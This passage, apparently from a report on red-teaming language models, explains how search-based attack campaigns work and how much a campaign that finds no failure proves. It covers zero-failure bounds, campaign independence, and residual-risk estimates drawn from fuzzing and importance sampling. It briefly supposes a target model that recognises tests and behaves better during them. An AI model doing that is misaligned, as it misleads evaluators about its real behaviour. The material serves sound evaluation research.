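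Practitioners often multiply the temperature by a fixed factor below 1 at each stage, which cools too fast to meet Hajek's condition. In the experiments that Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review, annealing with this schedule did better than the best specialised methods on some problems and worse on others. Testers can therefore infer little about how a short campaign will perform from whether its schedule meets the condition.

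The theorem also concerns the best-scoring inputs, which are not necessarily failures. If long, alarming refusals score highest, even annealing with a perfect schedule will settle on the prompts that produce them.

### Which problems suit which search

Mark Harman and Phil McMinn studied, in theory and on real programs, when genetic search justifies its added complexity. In their theory, it suits targets that split into separate conditions on separate inputs, provided the score improves as each condition comes closer to being met. Researchers call fitness landscapes of this kind Royal Roads. Suppose a branch requires a = b and c = d, and the score adds the distance between a and b to the distance between c and d. The input (3, 3, 1, 9) meets the first condition and (2, 8, 5, 5) meets the second. Crossover at the midpoint joins the first half of one to the second half of the other, producing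 (3, 3, 5, 5), which meets both.

When fitness improves steadily toward the target, crossover adds little and local search usually reaches the target in fewer runs. Harman and McMinn found both branches of this kind and branches that benefit from crossover in real programs, and simple local search often did better than genetic search. They then combined the two methods in a memetic algorithm. *Search–Based Testing, the Underlying Engine of Future Internet Testing* (Baars, Lakhotia and colleagues) reports that the combination was better suited to covering branches than either method alone.

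Crossover, which exchanges parts between prompts, could work well on requests to a car assistant if, for example, an unusual cuisine and heavy slang each make a bad answer more likely on their own. But if a failure depends on how the parts of one sentence work together, crossover will usually destroy that combination. Testers seldom know in advance which case they face, so when one algorithm finds nothing, that is weak evidence that another would also find nothing.

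### A bound that doesn't depend on the score

The theorem in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, October 2026) does not use a fitness landscape. It assumes that there are N possible attacks and that, in each round, the testers have a probability of at least ε of finding any given attack that still works. It also assumes that, before the next round begins, the developers permanently repair whatever the testers found.

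A given attack then survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one attack survives can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most N(1 − ε)^t. The rounds don't have to be independent, because the minimum chance ε applies whatever happened in earlier rounds.

With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound is above 1 for roughly the first 6,900 rounds, so it provides no information. By about 9,900 rounds it has fallen to 5%. In general, log(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough to bring the bound down to any level δ.

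Testers could achieve that ε without guidance by trying one of the 1,000 attacks at random in each round. By the paper's formula for this case, the last repair would come after 7,485 rounds on average. If repairs generalise, so that the attacks form 50 equal families and finding one member lets the developers fix its whole family, the average falls to 225 rounds.

The theorem describes a loop of testing and repair, whereas a null result comes from testing a system that stays the same. The proof still shows that if at least one attack works on such a system, the probability that t rounds find nothing is at most (1 − ε)^t. With ε = 0.001, this bound falls to 5% after about 3,000 rounds. The strength of the null result therefore depends only on ε and the number of rounds, not on N.

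### Whether free text meets the assumptions

Prompts of up to 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, form a finite list with about 10⁵⁰⁰ entries. N enters the formula for the number of rounds only through its logarithm, but it also limits ε. A team that tries one prompt per round can find at most one attack per round, so its chances of finding the individual attacks in any round can't add up to more than 1. If a million attacks work, ε can be at most one in a million, and bringing the bound down to 5% takes about 17 million rounds.

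Grouping paraphrases into families raises the chance of finding a failure, but the repair theorem then requires each repair to work for the whole family, including wordings nobody has tried.

The list of attacks may also grow, for example when a new version of a product accepts longer conversations. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defence still eventually covers each particular attack if every attack keeps some fixed chance of discovery. This does not guarantee that the defence will ever cover all attacks at once. In their example, the list is endless and the defence at round t covers attacks 1 to t, so every attack is eventually blocked, but attack t + 1 still works at round t.

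The assumption of a known minimum ε is the hardest to defend, and guided search tends to violate it. A search concentrates on inputs that score well, so once the population has converged, it may have almost no chance of discovering an attack far from those inputs. Majumdar and Chavan point out that using more diverse tests does not establish the minimum either. They allow the chance of discovery to shrink over time, as long as the chances across all rounds add up to infinity. This condition resembles Hajek's and is equally little help with a fixed budget.

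A team can guarantee a minimum ε by reserving part of its budget for unguided tests. Suppose that 10% of rounds use prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, and that each of these prompts has a 1% chance of finding a particular attack. Then ε for that attack is at least 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, whatever the guided search does in the other rounds. But the 1% is a guess if nobody has seen the attack before.

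ε also depends on the judge. If the judge always marks a certain kind of harmful answer as safe, ε is 0 for the attacks that produce such answers, and the search will not find those attacks however many rounds it runs.

### When a failed search is evidence about the model

A null result is evidence about the model to the extent that the same search, with the same score, judge and budget, would probably have found a failure if one existed. Checking whether scores improved during the campaign helps to assess this. If they never did, the search had nothing to guide it, and the null result is no stronger evidence than one from the same number of random mutations. It may be weaker, because mutations of a few starting prompts tend to stay close to those prompts.

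Scores that rise and then level off short of a failure are harder to interpret. The search may have reached a local optimum, or the model may resist attacks beyond that point. McMinn describes restarting from different inputs as a common way to sample more of the landscape. If many restarts level off at about the same score, a chance local optimum is less likely, but a deceptive score could produce the same pattern. If inputs get the best possible scores but a separate, trustworthy oracle finds no failure, the fitness function is at fault because it measures something other than failure.

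Changing only the score tests more directly whether the score caused a search to fail. Baars and colleagues replaced the standard branch score with one that accounts for all the conditions remaining on the path to the target. With the same algorithms and programs, local search needed 23.41% fewer evaluations on average and genetic search 7.78% fewer. Local search also covered branches more effectively, so the old score was responsible for some of its earlier failures. Testers of a language model can likewise repeat a campaign with a different score, and can run both versions on a positive control that contains a planted failure. If a guided search finds that failure no faster than random prompts do, the score isn't guiding the search.

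Even a search that passes this check can miss a failure if prompts close to triggering it score no better than any others. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular six-digit code. A prompt with five correct digits gets the same normal answer as a prompt with none, so even a perfect judge of the answers would score both the same, leaving the search on a plateau. A search that tries 1,000 different codes has a 99.9% chance of missing the right one, so a null result is almost no evidence that the failure is absent.

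## Statistical theory: how much a test that finds no failure proves

A test that finds no failure is easiest to interpret when it involved no search. Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from a fixed input distribution and runs each one once, and the judge makes no mistakes. If the model fails on a share p of prompts from that distribution, each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n.

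### The zero-failure bound

The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, testers rule out any p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate they can't rule out:

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a test of 520 prompts finds no failure, the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failure. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this model's rate is below 0.57%.

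Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients.

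A handful of runs without a failure proves little. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reran business tasks, such as closing a support case, on language-model agents and counted the runs in which the agent did damage. One Mistral model did damage in 4 of 16 runs of one task and in none of the 8 runs of each of several others. For zero in eight, the paper gives an upper limit of 37% on the rate of damage, using a two-sided 95% interval; the one-sided formula above gives 31%. An agent that did damage in a quarter of its runs would still have about a one-in-ten chance of doing none in eight.

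When nothing fails, the bound depends only on n, so ranking systems by their bounds ranks them by how much testing they received. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can have this kind of unintended effect when people use them in later decisions. It recommends starting from an explicit prior, a probability distribution for what the tester believed about the failure rate before testing. A tester who claims to know nothing still has to choose a prior, and the choice affects the estimate. After 520 clean prompts, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 522. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, gives about half that.

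### How far a clean result should shift belief

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change the odds that a model is too risky. The calculation compares the hypothesis that the model fails at an elevated rate, p_u, with the hypothesis that it fails at an acceptable rate, p_s = r × p_u. Most of the examples use r = 0.5.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

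[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. With 520 prompts, p_u = 0.1% and p_s = 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the chance of elevated risk at 44%, down from 50%.

To bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ, a tester needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)], or roughly −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)].

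Kaur derives τ = 1/(L × O), where deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one and O is the prior odds of elevated risk. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay needs τ = 0.01. The table lists how many clean, independent prompts each claim requires, with r = 0.5 wherever the claim concerns odds.

| Claim | p_u = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
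|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of elevated risk halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model failing at rate p_u would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The formula also gives the minimum harm rate at which a clean result can reach the threshold. If a team can run at most N independent prompts, p_u must be above about −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]. With N = 100,000 and τ = 0.5, that minimum is 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, no clean result within the prompt limit will halve the odds, however varied the prompts are. The regulator's stricter threshold raises the minimum to about 9 in 100,000. The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption, and running ten times as many would lower the minimum tenfold.

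Kaur works for APIsec, a security company that may benefit if customers conclude that fixed benchmarks are not enough. But the algebra is short enough to check by hand, and Kaur says the underlying mathematics dates from 1983. The choice of r deserves more scrutiny, because distinguishing a risky model from one that fails half as often takes about twice as many prompts as distinguishing it from one that never fails.

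Kaur also argues that when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the two are equally strong at an elevated rate of 0.13%. At 1%, a clean result carries 3.8 bits of evidence and a single failure 2.8, where each bit doubles or halves the odds. But at that rate a single failure also points towards the safer model, because a tester would expect about five failures from the riskier model and two or three from the safer one. Kaur notes this reversal, which begins at 0.27%. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the elevated rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

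Kaur then applied the formulas to eight public test suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for the 5% claim at a harm rate of 1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, 59% of the time. None of the suites has an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time. Their chances range from 15% to 59%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. The audit compares the suites' sizes more than their quality, because the harm rates are assumptions and the number of prompts is the only input specific to each suite. One of the eight, XSTest, measures whether models refuse safe requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz.

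### Why a campaign counts as one trial

All these calculations require that no prompt depend on the model's earlier answers. A search breaks that condition because it builds each batch of prompts from the earlier ones that scored best. In Kaur's example, an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply. The hundred prompts together count as one trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

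Suppose a team runs 20 independent campaigns of 1,000 prompts each and finds no failure. With the 20 campaigns as the trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a new campaign would find a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. This bound applies to campaigns of the same design, with the same budget, judge and way of choosing starting prompts. Treating the 20,000 prompts as independent trials would give an invalid bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/20,000), or 0.015%.

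The true failure rate can be far above 0.015%. Suppose one campaign in ten reaches a region where failures are common and 300 of its 1,000 prompts fail, while the other nine find no failures. Over many campaigns, 3% of all prompts fail, which is 200 times the supposed bound. Yet the chance that 20 campaigns all miss the region is 0.9^20, or 12%.

Lowering the valid bound to 5% takes 59 clean campaigns, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. A team could instead split its 20,000 prompts into 200 campaigns of 100, which would give a bound of 1.5%. But that bound would apply only to a search that stops after 100 prompts, perhaps before it has made any progress.

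The campaigns must also stay independent. If the team seeds the fourth campaign with the best prompts from the third, or rewrites the mutation rules after watching the first ten, the 20 campaigns are no longer repeated trials of one design.

### Why attack success rate doesn't measure evidence

A search that sent the model the same greeting 1,000 times would also get the 13.9% bound after 20 campaigns that found no failure. The strength of the evidence depends on two further probabilities.

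Let q1 be the chance that one campaign succeeds against a model with elevated risk, and q0 the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean campaign is (1 − q1)/(1 − q0), and Kaur measures the evidence in bits as

|log2[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]|.

If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, the ratio is 1/9 and one clean campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed benchmark comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much. A well-designed search can therefore test for harm rates below the minimum for fixed benchmarks, because it raises the chance of a failure in each trial.

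If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.85, the ratio is 2/3, and a clean campaign provides only 0.58 bits of evidence. Five clean campaigns provide 2.92 bits, still less than one campaign in the first case. If both rates are 0.9, a clean campaign provides no evidence. Attack success rate can't distinguish these cases because it measures how often a procedure succeeded against the models it was tried on, not how often it would succeed against an acceptable model. A high q0 could come from a judge that often raises false alarms, or from a definition of failure so broad that every model meets it.

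The same formula applies to the 20 clean campaigns. They cut the odds of elevated risk by a factor of about 130,000 if q1 is 0.5 and q0 is 0.1, but by less than a fifth if q1 is 0.02 and q0 is 0.01, even though the bound is 13.9% in both cases.

These rates are illustrative. Measuring q1 requires a positive control, and the estimate carries over only if the search works as well on the real target as on the control. If the target recognised tests and behaved better during them, the estimate of q1 would be too high. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q0, which gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

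### Prompts that pass or fail together

Fixed test sets can violate independence too. Their writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results for prompts from the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

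Suppose a test set has 500 prompts in 20 families of 25, and none of them produces a failure. If the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.6%. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the set is equivalent to about 147 independent prompts and the rule of three gives a bound of roughly 2%. With ρ = 1, every family passes or fails as a whole, so the set is equivalent to only 20 independent prompts and the bound is 13.9%, the same as for the 20 campaigns.

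Kaur cautions that the design effect is an approximation for variances and shouldn't simply be substituted into the exact formula. A beta-binomial model represents the dependence directly by giving each family its own failure rate. For these 500 prompts with ρ = 0.1, it gives a bound of about 1.2%, twice the bound that assumes independence but well below the rough bound from the design effect.

Repeated sampling raises a related problem, which Kaur illustrates with Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts, which according to Gizmodo included common jailbreaks found online. Four drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts that would do so. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and the card doesn't report how many were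 harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples, so responses to the same prompt varied.

Users receive responses, so the missing figure is more relevant to a deployment claim. In a preliminary review of nine documents that AI companies published about their models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none that reported how the trials depended on one another.

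*BEAVER* (2025) treats the two units separately. For each prompt, it calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that the model's output breaks a rule. It calls the prompt risky if that probability exceeds a threshold, such as a 10% chance of revealing an address from the leaked Enron data. It then samples prompts to estimate what share of them are risky, so only this share is a statistical estimate.

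### A bound applies to one input distribution

*Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, includes the input distribution in the claim. A certificate might state that a response is safe with probability at least 0.99 when the prompt comes from a specified distribution of harm-eliciting prompts. The tester draws independent prompts from that distribution and uses the results to compute an interval for this probability.

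The certificate covers only prompts drawn from the test distribution. Suppose a model fails on every prompt in Welsh and on no others. If one test prompt in a million is in Welsh, 520 test prompts will almost certainly all pass, and the 0.57% bound will be correct for the test distribution. But the failure rate will be 100% in a service whose users write only in Welsh. The 520 passes don't rule this out, and testing more English prompts wouldn't either.

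To apply the bound to real use, a tester needs an assumption that relates real use to the test, for example that no prompt is more than c times as likely in real use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the rate under the test distribution. If c is 10, a bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%, and if c is 175 or more, the bound is useless. In the Welsh case, c is a million. Any such assumption is fragile, because attackers can concentrate on prompts that were rare in the test.

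Kaur compared two public attack benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries. Prompts within the benchmarks had similarity scores of 0.18 to 0.19 with each other and about 0.06 with the real queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, though they were never meant to. The comparison doesn't show how closely they resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

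The link is harder to establish for a search because its input distribution changes as it runs. Interpreting its failure count requires other methods, including estimators for failures not yet seen.

### The older argument about ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers studied the limits of failure-free tests decades before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testing one copy until it failed would therefore take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take about 114 years.

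Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the data and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy reduces the testing needed only if the redundant components can be assumed to fail independently. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million and the majority decides, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion, provided the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli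 point out that showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as the original problem. Similarly, multiplying the failure rates of a language model and its filter is valid only if prompts that get past the filter are no more likely than others to defeat the model.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by examining how much confidence a failure-free run justifies. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the software's reliability and sees t hours without a failure should expect a 50% chance of another t hours without one. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, that observer must first see a billion. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must have expected nearly that many before testing began. A good record with earlier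 products adds some confidence, but not enough to make up for the missing test hours.

They proposed designing systems so that nobody has to rely on such claims. They recommended keeping critical functions simple, changing trusted designs in small steps, and putting safety functions into separate subsystems that are easier to analyse. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so other protections had to provide any further reliability needed. A comparable safeguard for a language-model agent could be a short, separate program that blocks payments above a fixed limit, regardless of the model's output.

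Butler and Finelli were more pessimistic. They thought the choice was to lower the reliability requirement or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and found neither appealing. Engineers choosing between redundant programs and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) would have to rely on extrapolation or on arguments that no experiment could confirm.

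Language models are cheaper to test than aircraft, but bounding the failure probability at one in a billion would still take about three billion independent prompts without a failure. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can claim, which depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence they need. Faster computers had made longer tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted. If a judge catches only half of all failures, the true bound is twice the calculated one.

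Formal proof avoids sampling, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tried to give mathematical guarantees for classifiers that flag harmful prompts. Under a statistical model of such prompts, it could guarantee correct classification for 90% of the probability mass with a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% with Llama-3.1-8B and 55% with BERT. A different decision threshold raised the BERT figure to 100%. These percentages also depend on a chosen distribution, so applying them to real prompts requires an assumption about how the two are related.

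## Estimating the failures a search has not yet found

The zero-failure bound applies only when every prompt passes. Once some prompts have failed, the tester wants to know the residual risk, which is the probability that the next prompt reveals a new kind of failure. Ecologists face a similar problem when they collect insects in a rainforest. Their sample contains many insects from common species and only one or two from some rare ones, and they use these counts to estimate how much they have missed.

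### Testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' methods to software testing. Each test input counts as one captured animal, and each behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code or a type of crash, counts as a species. Böhme hypothesises that the rare species already in the sample are a guide to those still missing, which are probably rarer still. For a language model, the species could be failure clusters, with all passing responses counted as one very common species.

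Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the classic estimate of the chance that the next input belongs to a new species while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

f₁/n,

where n is the number of inputs and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once, known as singletons.

This works because independent inputs from a fixed distribution could have come in any order, so any of the n inputs could have come last. The last input is a discovery only if no other input belongs to its species. The share of inputs that are the only member of their species, f₁/n, therefore estimates the chance that the last input is a discovery. If species i has probability p_i, the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1) over all species, which is exactly the chance that input n is new after n − 1 others. The chance for input n + 1 is slightly lower,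 so the estimate is a little too high on average, but the difference is tiny when n is large.

Suppose a tester runs 2,000 independent prompts, gets 100 failures, and sorts them into 20 clusters, 12 of which contain a single failure. The estimated chance that the next prompt reveals a new kind of failure is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. The overall failure rate is 5%, so most further failures would be of kinds already found. A count of 12 can vary by three or four between test sets, so repeating the test might well give 0.4% or 0.8%.

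The estimate doesn't measure how many kinds of failure the search has missed or how severe they are. A total probability of 0.6% could come from 60 kinds with a chance of 1 in 10,000 each, or from 6,000 kinds with a chance of 1 in a million each.

If no prompt fails, there are no singletons among the failures, so the estimate is zero, which isn't credible. For ordinary software, Böhme instead counts every new behaviour, harmful or not. A new kind of failure is also a new behaviour, so the chance of finding any new behaviour (the *discovery probability*) is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new kind of failure. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* teaches this method for campaigns that find no vulnerability. A tester could cluster all of a language model's responses, including the passes, and count each new cluster as a new behaviour. But the upper limit holds only if a new kind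 of failure would land in a new cluster. An answer with a subtly wrong drug dose would probably join the cluster of correct answers about doses, so the tester wouldn't count it as new.

### Finer clusters give a higher estimate

Failure clusters depend on how the tester draws them, unlike species in ecology, which exist before anyone counts them. The 100 failures in the example could therefore support very different estimates.

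| How the tester groups the 100 failures | Clusters seen once | Estimated chance of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster for all failures | 0 | 0% |
| 20 clusters, by type of harm | 12 | 0.6% |
| 60 clusters, by harm and style of request | 45 | 2.3% |
| Every failure in its own cluster | 100 | 5% |

At the finest setting, each failure is its own cluster, so every failure counts as new and the estimate equals the failure rate. A team that stops testing when the estimate falls below 1% could stop if it groups the failures into 20 clusters, but not if it groups the same failures into 60.

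Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh found this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), using data from motion sensors worn by two people. They sorted 1,533 short recordings into 14 activities, such as walking. Dividing these further by the tilt of the sensor gave 44 groups, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. At each step, more of the data fell into groups with too few examples. With a still finer division, they estimated that about 95% of real use would fall into groups with fewer than five examples. They calculated these shares from observed frequencies rather than with the Good-Turing formula, but the cause is the same, because splitting a group can only reduce the number of examples in each part.

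A tester should therefore choose the clustering before the campaign, based on how the developers will use the result. If one repair would fix all the failures in a cluster, splitting that cluster further only makes the testing look less complete. Reporting the estimate under a coarser and a finer clustering also helps.

### Guided search makes the estimate too low

The argument for f₁/n holds only if the inputs could have come in any order, which isn't true of a guided search because later inputs are derived from earlier ones.

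Suppose a search tries 1,900 prompts without a failure and then finds a promising parent. Among the next 100 prompts, ten fail, each in a new way. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next prompt fails in a new way is 10/2,000, or 0.5%. But if the search continues from the same parent, the actual chance may be close to 10%. The first 1,900 prompts lower the estimate even though the search no longer produces prompts like them.

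Researchers have studied this adaptive bias mostly in fuzzing, which is automated testing with large numbers of randomly altered inputs. A *blackbox* fuzzer alters the same starting inputs, or seeds, throughout, while a *greybox* fuzzer adds every input that reaches new code to its seeds, much as a genetic search keeps its best prompts as parents. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators made for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk of a greybox campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below the permitted risk might have to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer before the true risk falls that low.

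*Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) describes some of the experiments behind this work. Liyanage and colleagues modified LibFuzzer, a widely used greybox fuzzer, to also calculate the true discovery probability, and found that the standard estimates were far too low. In simulations, the probability of finding a given bug rose during the campaign, whereas the standard estimators assume that it stays constant.

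Böhme's original experiments had been more encouraging. The greybox fuzzer AFL ran on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates became more accurate as the campaigns grew longer. This may be because adaptive bias shrinks as the fuzzer generates more inputs, which Liyanage showed under some assumptions. Testers of language models can take little reassurance from this, because Liyanage's campaigns reached a billion inputs, while the search of the car assistants reached only about 1,000.

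### Dependence makes the estimate too high

In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) report the opposite error, finding that the Good-Turing estimator substantially overestimates the discovery probability.

They explain that the estimate can exceed 1 because one run of a program covers many pieces of code at once. In their example, the first run covers 23 pieces, all of them singletons, so the estimate is 23/1 = 23, which can't be a probability. After 99 runs, only four singletons remain and the estimate is a sensible 0.04. Run 100 then enters a rarely used part of the program, where a single path covers about 1,000 pieces of code. That one unusual run raises the number of singletons to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21.

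Good-Turing here estimates how many new pieces of code the next run will cover, not the chance that it covers at least one. To estimate that chance, Lee and Böhme count the runs that contain at least one singleton. Ma and Chao developed this method with classical Chinese poetry in mind, where rare characters often occur in the same line. In the example, the count rises from two runs to three, which raises the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03.

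They compared both estimates with the true discovery probability on eight real programs, using blackbox fuzzing. After each period of testing, they ran the same number of further inputs and counted how many covered something new. The median error of the new estimate was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. The reduction in error ranged from fiftyfold on the database program SQLite to almost none on the image library libpng. If the rule was to stop once the discovery probability fell to 1 in 1,000, the right time to stop on SQLite was after 6.4 minutes. A tester using the new estimate would have stopped after 7.2 minutes, and one using Good-Turing after almost six hours.

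Even the better estimate was a very loose limit on the risk of actual bugs. On four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find, its average error ranged from 39 to 348 times the true risk, because most new behaviour is harmless. A tester who clusters all of a language model's responses should expect a similarly loose limit, since a model can easily keep producing new kinds of harmless answers indefinitely.

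The two findings are compatible because they concern different errors. Dependence between covered items raises the estimate, while a search that improves as it learns lowers it. Blackbox fuzzing has only the first problem, but greybox fuzzing has both. The net error depends on the program and on how the estimator handles each problem.

In Lee and Böhme's tests with a greybox fuzzer, different estimators gave very different results. One estimator from the 2021 work, which counts only the singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last added a seed, was too low by at least two orders of magnitude on all eight programs. Another averages separate estimates for each seed, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks that seed. It was too high by nearly two orders of magnitude on average, partly because newly added seeds received a high default value. Correcting this second estimator for dependence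 helped, but the result was still about twice the true value on SQLite and about 600 times the true value on the compression library zlib.

For language models, whether the estimate errs high or low depends on what the tester counts. If every failing response belongs to exactly one cluster, dependence within a response can't inflate the estimate, and the main danger in a guided search is an estimate that is too low. If one long agent run can leak data, delete a file and misreport both, the tester should count the runs that show at least one failure seen in no other run, rather than the separate failures.

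Other researchers have tried to predict how a campaign will progress. Liyanage found that the discovery probability falls roughly as a power of the number of inputs. Lines fitted to the first 10,000 inputs of billion-input campaigns explained more than 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the true value for most programs. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, examines how well a tester can predict when a campaign will meet a stopping rule, such as covering fewer than ten new branches per 15 minutes.

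Estimating the total that a fuzzer could cover is harder. In 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues examined a hypothesis that adaptive bias is smallest when the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. Checking it requires programs whose maximum coverage is known, and for most real programs it isn't. Testers of language models are in a worse position because they have no agreed list of items to cover.

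### Searching with known probabilities

Adaptive bias arises when the tester ignores how the search changed its distribution. If the tester knows the probability with which the search produced each prompt, the results can be corrected. *Importance sampling* does this by drawing prompts from a distribution q that favours failures and giving each one the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of prompt x in the distribution of interest. The failure rate under p is then the average of

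[p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if x fails, 0 if it passes).

Suppose one type of failing prompt makes up one in a million user messages but one in ten search prompts. Each such failure is weighted by the ratio of these rates, 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. A thousand search prompts would include about 100 of these failures, giving an estimated failure rate of 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million. Randomly sampling user messages would take about a million prompts to find one such failure.

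Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on three very small models with one, two and four layers. A model "failed" when its most likely next token was one particular target. They chose targets whose true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could make only 65,536 calls to the model, so random sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

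They tried two versions of importance sampling. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raises the target's score, and refines these probabilities from batch to batch. These updates don't distort the estimate, because each batch gets weights based on the distribution that produced it. The other version changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change by a rule much like that of simulated annealing, but at a constant temperature. It is based on an algorithm other researchers designed to find jailbreaks. Both versions beat random sampling. Adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and changing one token at a time worked better on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

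Wu and Hilton conclude that any method for finding failures can also be used to estimate their probability, as long as the tester can calculate the ratios p(x)/q(x). The estimate is right on average only if q gives some probability to every failing prompt that can occur under p. If half of the failures are in Welsh and the search never writes Welsh, the estimate will be half the true rate. If the search writes Welsh very rarely, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

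A failure that the search can't find also contributes nothing to the estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark and report that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

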